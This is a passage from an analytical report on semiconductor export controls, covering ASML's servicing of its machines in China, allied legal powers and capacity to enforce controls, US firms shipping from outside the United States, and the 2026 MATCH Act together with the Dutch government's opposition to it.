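Allen and Goldston write that the Dutch government "allegedly declined" to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts for them. If the government did refuse, that did not end ASML's service business there. A Chinese news report, 王's *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (2026), said that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was still discussing a withdrawal as a hypothetical in November 2026. A less reliable Chinese report, 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), said that a service ban was still under discussion and that ASML was trying to keep serving its Chinese customers within the existing rules. Chiu also wrote in October 2026 of "continued allied and U.S. servicing".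 It is unclear whether the Dutch government changed its mind, issued narrower licences or had never refused outright.

Dutch law still allows ASML to service its machines in China, but requires licences for controlled parts and technology. The US persons rule places further limits on ASML's American employees.

### Could allies restrict services under existing law?

Allen and Goldston recommend that allied governments restrict their citizens' support for advanced-node production in China, and argue that most could do so without new legislation. The EU and its members can already control services connected with weapons of mass destruction and military uses. Allen and Goldston consider it a political choice whether advanced chip production falls into these categories. As a precedent, they cite allied officials who told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing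 powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new laws.

The Dutch government has already accepted part of the reasoning, since the explanatory note to its 2023 order on chipmaking machines mentions weapons of mass destruction. If the machines pose this danger, so does servicing them.

But the Dutch government had more legal freedom to control the machines than to control services for them. Article 9 of the EU regulation allowed it to control goods for reasons of public security. The rules on services refer to specific uses, so to restrict servicing the government would have to show a connection with weapons of mass destruction or a covered military use, even if the factory's visible product was a phone processor. A company that lost business could challenge the government's interpretation.

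This difficulty remains despite the Russian precedent. The officials' account suggests that governments can interpret their laws more broadly when they want to, but not that every reinterpretation would survive a challenge. The EU also relied on sanctions against Russia because its export controls were too limited, and sanctions require all member states to agree.

Allen and Goldston mention that South Korea has used a law protecting industrial technology to stop companies transferring know-how to China, without having to show a link to weapons of mass destruction. Taiwan also uses laws outside its export control system to restrict its citizens from helping the Chinese chip industry. These examples suggest that the Netherlands and Japan could limit technical help without adopting the American view of advanced chips, though they might need new laws.

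Allen and his co-authors found that none of the allies they studied has a meaningful equivalent to the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. They recommend that allies create one, with new legislation if necessary, but do not establish whether the Netherlands or Japan would need legislation. China gave itself a comparable power over foreign-made goods in its 2024 export control regulation.

### Capacity and will

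Allen and Goldston think effective controls require a government to have legal authority, the capacity to enforce its rules (money, staff and technology), and the will to use its powers.

Capacity is limited even in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, received $222.4 million for 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office in 2025. Yet the bureau's licensing workload had roughly doubled since 2012 while its budget for this work had stayed almost flat after inflation, and its staff were using computer systems from 2006 and 2008. The authors recommend more spending and heavier penalties, including prison sentences. They point out that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a fine worth only about 3 percent of its illegal shipments to a company on the Entity List. A services rule would need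 still more capacity, since customs officers cannot inspect help given over the phone the way they inspect shipped goods.

The authors consider persuasion the key to the problem of will. Former US officials have said that allied governments do not really understand why Washington imposed its China-specific controls, and see no national or common security reason for them. This does not describe the Dutch government well. Its defence ministry concluded in a 2020 memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The Dutch government recognised the danger, though it would not necessarily agree to every measure Washington proposed.

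The commercial cost is one reason for Dutch reluctance. China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to 快科技, and ASML expected the share to be about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). A US ban on both selling and servicing would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Japan has even more reason to worry, because its equipment industry as a whole made about half its sales in China in the first three quarters of 2024.

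Both countries also have to consider Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow this", and after Japan proposed further controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Allen and Goldston accept that the fear is legitimate and cite China's antitrust investigation of the US chip company Nvidia as an example of what could happen.

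By late 2026 Dutch ministers were objecting above all to American compulsion under the MATCH Act, a US bill to make allies align their equipment controls with American rules or face restrictions on their firms. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg and Reuters accounts, reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill and was prepared to consider countermeasures if it passed. These objections would not rule out a restriction on services that the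 Dutch government chose itself, but American pressure may make one harder to defend at home.

### Would an end to servicing backfire?

Fouquet argues that it would. At an event held by the news site Semafor in November 2026, he said that ASML knows the condition of its machines because it maintains them. If its engineers left, he argued, somebody else would immediately take over under another brand, and ASML would lose control of the machines while the factories kept running. He said this had already happened with equipment from some of ASML's peers.

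Fouquet has a commercial interest in the question, because maintenance brings in steady revenue. And if others can replace ASML's engineers so easily, Chinese factories do not depend on them very much, and ASML has less control to lose than he suggests. He also does not say how well the other companies' machines in his example worked afterwards, which matters because a factory can keep running while it produces fewer good chips.

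*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous author who has worked in lithography for 30 years, gives a more detailed version of the argument. The author estimates that China has 350 immersion machines in operation, worth more than $25 billion. If ASML had to stop servicing them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work and study the machines part by part. The toolmaker could also gain access to the data they generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories cannot see. The author expects Chinese companies to make little progress in advanced lithography without this access, and so sees no urgent need for a service ban.

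The consequences may be less severe if Gilli and colleagues are right that physical access does not provide the skills needed to reproduce or even maintain such complex machines. But they were writing about access to one EUV machine or some of its components. Engineers who maintained hundreds of working immersion machines would have far more opportunity to learn.

Chiu reaches the opposite conclusion from @lithos_graphein. Chiu argues that China's new immersion machines are not yet ready for production, but that continued allied and US servicing is speeding up their progress, and that the US could respond under its existing rules. China's leading chipmakers might receive a domestic machine before the end of 2026.

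Much of this disagreement is about timing. The United States and its allies have reason to restrict foreign servicing now if Chinese machines will soon be good enough, because servicing will then lose its value as leverage. If good Chinese machines are many years away, a ban could give Chinese toolmakers the experience they lack. The start of Chinese production in 2026 favours Chiu's view of the timing, but it does not show that the machines can work reliably in an advanced factory, or that foreign servicing has helped to develop them.

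The case against a complete withdrawal applies only partly to Allen and Goldston's proposal, which would restrict support for advanced-node production but let ASML keep servicing machines in factories that make older chips. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would go further and cut off servicing of immersion machines, according to @lithos_graphein. The narrower rule would leave fewer machines for Chinese toolmakers to take over, but ASML would have to know which chips each customer was making.

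## US controls without allied consent: sales data, foreign-made goods and the MATCH Act

Allen found evidence that American equipment makers, like the Japanese chemical producers, had avoided national controls by shipping from other countries. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, November 2024), he compared the China sales of the three largest US firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) with US equipment exports to China.

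### Sales and shipments

To estimate sales, Allen took each firm's reported revenue from China and subtracted services and unrelated businesses, such as equipment for making displays. This left revenue from chipmaking equipment shipped to China from anywhere in the world. For exports, he used US International Trade Commission data on semiconductor machinery shipped to China from the United States.

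If the ratio of sales to exports is 1, everything the firms sold in China could have come from the United States. At higher ratios, the share shipped from elsewhere is 1 − (1 ÷ ratio).

| Year | Ratio of sales to exports | Implied share shipped from outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 68% |

These shares are approximate. The ratios are rounded, so the true share for 2016 could be between about 5 and 13 percent, and the 2024 figure dates from before the year had ended. The sales data cover three firms, while the export data cover every company that ships from the United States, so the calculation probably understates how much the three firms shipped from elsewhere. However, a machine built in California and sent to China through a warehouse in Singapore may count as an export to Singapore, so the 68 percent is not the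 share that the firms manufactured abroad.

Allen thinks export controls probably caused the shift. Industry sources told CSIS that US firms were at first looking for a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from US soil. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that a new rule would affect the machines KLA made in California. The company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest manufacturing site in Malaysia. More recently, Chinese customers have told suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

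Lower costs and closeness to Asian customers could also explain the new factories, and the ratio was already rising before the strictest controls. But it rose much faster after 2020, and Wallace's remarks show that at least one firm knew its foreign factories fell outside the rules.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the same three firms earned $19 billion in China in 2025, while direct shipments from the United States to China fell a further 34 percent. China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods gave the firms another reason to ship from elsewhere that year.

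Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its strategic benefits. By drawbacks he means production moving abroad, foreign rivals replacing American suppliers, and Chinese investment in substitutes. His shipping data are good evidence of the first drawback, but they do not measure the benefits. If half measures are the worst choice, a government could just as well drop its controls as tighten them. Allen rejects dropping them because he believes China would pursue its own equipment industry whatever the United States did.

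### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that revenue from China pays for research that keeps American firms ahead, and that losing access to American machines gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in replacements. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made the second argument in October 2026, when he told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology, as Zhang reported.

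Up to 2024 the controls had not reduced the leading firms' Chinese revenue. The three US companies' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016, and ASML and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest also did better in China than elsewhere. Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese customers bought early because they expected further controls. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon, because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Early buying delays some of the lost revenue, so these sales don't show that the controls cost the firms nothing.

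Allen's better answer to the revenue argument is that demand for equipment depends on how many chips the world wants, so if a Chinese factory cannot buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will need it instead. Dassen himself told analysts in 2024 that ASML bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers, with no separate element for China. The argument works for advanced machines, for which Chinese buyers have no domestic alternative, but foreign firms could still lose sales of older equipment to Chinese toolmakers.

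In 2023 that loss was still small. Chinese firms supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China, according to CSIS, though the research firm Bernstein put the second figure at about 15 percent. Almost all of the Chinese firms' equipment was for making older chips. The two estimates differ enough that comparing an early figure from one source with a later figure from the other could show rapid growth where there was little.

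Allen's main reply to the second argument is that China wanted its own equipment industry long before the United States restricted exports. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015 a roadmap for the industrial policy "Made in China 2025" set targets for equipment:

- Chinese suppliers should provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020, and 30 percent for 20–14 nm before 2025.
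- China should produce its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

The government backed these goals with money, including $1.3 billion in state support for the toolmaker Naura in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls.

This history shows that US controls did not create China's ambition, though they may have made Chinese chipmakers more willing to help fulfil it. A factory manager has little reason to buy an inferior domestic machine just to meet a state target, but the risk of losing a foreign supplier gives him one. YMTC, for example, began its campaign to remove American technology before significant controls applied to it.

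The results so far count against the strongest version of the critics' argument. In September 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips, but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. China also appears to have missed its target for immersion DUV, since the reports that a Shanghai company had begun making such machines date only from 2026. If the controls sped up China's equipment industry, they did not speed it up enough to meet targets set before the controls began. But the targets may have been unrealistic, and nobody knows how far China would have got without the controls.

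Allen also points to industries in which China advanced without any US export controls, including solar cells and electric cars. After Tesla began its push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018, it worked closely with local suppliers, which came to provide more than 95 percent of the parts for its Shanghai factory. These suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors, and many of Tesla's early Chinese employees have moved to those companies. But the case supports restrictions on technical help better than restrictions on sales, because Tesla taught its suppliers how to make parts for its cars, while ASML sells finished machines that it builds outside China.

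Allen also answers the critics with a thought experiment, which he repeated to the Senate in December 2025. Suppose the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines. By the critics' reasoning, the sales would give American shipyards more money for research and weaken China's reasons to build its own submarines, so the American lead would grow. Allen thinks China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it would never trust the supply to last.

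The example shows that a determined government may keep funding a strategic industry even when it can import. But the choice of submarines favours Allen's conclusion, because they differ from chipmaking equipment. The only buyer would be the Chinese state, whereas chipmakers are companies that compete on cost and quality and may prefer a better foreign machine. Equipment makers also rely far more on Chinese revenue than American submarine builders do. And most people would oppose the submarine sale because of what the Chinese navy could do with the boats, even if it slowed China's shipyards. Allen calls the example "admittedly extreme", and it cannot settle how Chinese chipmakers behave.

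Allen is more cautious about his data on research spending. He collected figures for the eight largest listed Chinese equipment firms and found very rapid growth since 2015, which slowed somewhat after 2021. He offers two explanations:

- Controls up to 2020 made China more eager to build its own equipment but did little to stop foreigners from helping. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did restrict that help, and so slowed growth.
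- Chinese chipmakers spent so much on stockpiling foreign machines that they temporarily bought fewer domestic ones.

Allen says the data cannot establish the first explanation. The second implies that growth will pick up again once customers have installed their stockpiles. Another possible explanation is that percentage growth tends to slow as companies get bigger. The figures also leave out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish theirs. Huawei is a serious omission because a 2022 patent and a Dutch newspaper report about a former ASML employee both suggest that it is investing in lithography.

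The research figures therefore only weakly support the view that the later controls held Chinese toolmakers back. Allen believes no change in US policy would persuade China to give up its goal, and that the United States and its allies should make that goal as expensive and complicated to reach as they can.

### The December 2024 rule

In December 2024, a month after the study, the US Commerce Department closed part of the gap Allen had measured by extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule to many types of chipmaking equipment made outside the United States. A listed machine that an American company built in Singapore or Malaysia could now need a US licence for export to China, so moving production to those countries no longer avoided the control.

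The rule also covered equipment from South Korea, which had no comparable controls of its own. But the department exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. Dutch and Japanese companies exporting from home continued to follow their own governments' rules, even where these were looser than the American ones.

The exemption rewarded the Netherlands and Japan for joining in 2023 and avoided a dispute with them. It also left the most important foreign suppliers outside the new rule. South Korea, whose equipment makers matter less, had to accept US jurisdiction, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep servicing advanced Chinese factories.

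ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US government has not substantially updated its chip controls since then. The Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten them and has considered loosening some. Members of Congress have tried to take over.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress in April 2026. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ChinaTalk found the two versions identical in substance, although the Senate version emphasizes "positive incentives" for allies more and the House version is more coercive.

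Under the 27 March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), US officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories concerned and would immediately ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had done so, or name those that had not. They would then have to impose US controls directly for any countries they named. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

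The draft bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", including those the Dutch rules still leave out. Under the bill, the United States and its allies would refuse licences for these machines anywhere in China, except for existing factories whose owners are based outside China and the other countries of concern. The bill also names several kinds of deposition and etching equipment, and officials could add any machine that China does not yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

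The bill would apply stricter rules to certain factories, including all Chinese-owned plants that make advanced-node chips and any plant that SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong has ever owned. Because the bill covers each of these companies as a whole, suppliers would no longer need to know what a particular SMIC plant produces, but it would also restrict much ordinary chip production.

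Companies would need a licence for any servicing at these factories, and officials would apply a policy of denial. The draft defines servicing broadly, including repairs, installation, training, software updates, troubleshooting and remote advice. The requirement would close the gap in Dutch and Japanese law that Allen and Goldston identified, and would go further than their proposal, which concerned only support for advanced-node production.

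The bill bases US authority over these machines on their American content. The House draft lowers the threshold for American components from 25 percent to zero. The 25 percent threshold had kept the United States from blocking ASML's EUV sale on its own. The draft also covers any machine containing chips presumably designed or made with US technology, which today means practically every machine. Alternatively, officials could restrict how foreign companies use essential components that already fall under US jurisdiction. That would avoid claiming authority over the whole machine, but would have much the same effect on a company that cannot replace those components.

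An ally could end the US controls on its exports by adopting equivalent ones, but the United States would reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. ChinaTalk describes the bill as nearly permanent because a president could not reverse it alone, but the House draft would expire after five years. That is long enough to bind the current administration but too short to guarantee the lasting lead that supporters want.

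The deadline would be tight for the Netherlands. In 2023 the Dutch government published its first controls 114 days after announcing them, and they took effect 177 days after the announcement. At that pace it would miss the 150-day deadline but could meet the extended one. It could probably restrict the remaining immersion machines by ministerial order, as it did the others. Restricting service work would take longer if that required a new law.

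### Compulsion and its precedent

If allied companies ignored the US rules, the United States could fine them, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology. ChinaTalk describes an earlier attempt to impose US rules abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later.

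ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act has better prospects than the 1982 pipeline order. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, whereas it issued the 1982 order with little consultation. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while equipment sales to China mainly benefit particular companies. Both points have some merit, but the second understates the stakes for the Netherlands. ASML is the country's most important technology company, and the Dutch government treats control over its export policy as a matter of sovereignty.

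The United States also has more leverage now, because ASML needs a continuous supply of American parts, whereas a pipeline contractor could finish the job with equipment it already had. Open defiance is therefore unlikely. A more realistic danger is that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, just as US firms moved their shipments to avoid controls on exports from American soil. The zero threshold makes this much harder, but it also gives companies a reason to remove even minor American components.

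### The defence bill and the European response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version, H.R. 8170, on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two AI chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

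On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. The 150-day period for allies remained.

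How much this concession matters depends on how officials would treat the applications. The House draft also required a licence for servicing, and it amounted to a ban only because officials had to refuse. If the final text drops that instruction, the administration could let ASML continue servicing, perhaps in exchange for something in talks with China or the Netherlands. A law binding the president was meant to prevent that kind of bargaining.

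The Dutch government had been trying to stop the bill since at least June, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised it in Washington with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, Quell reported. The House draft exempts existing foreign-owned factories, so it would not go quite that far. But it covers three broad classes of equipment on the US control list unless officials decide otherwise, so the losses could extend well beyond immersion machines.

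As the vote approached, Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026). On 2 December, Jetten criticised the bill again in Paris alongside French President Emmanuel Macron, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

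The next day the lower house of the Dutch parliament decided on the unusual step of writing to Congress itself, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported. On 4 December Jetten said the cabinet would send its own letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). If the bill becomes law before the end of the year, the Netherlands and Japan will have until about late May 2027 to match the US controls, or late August if US officials grant the extension.
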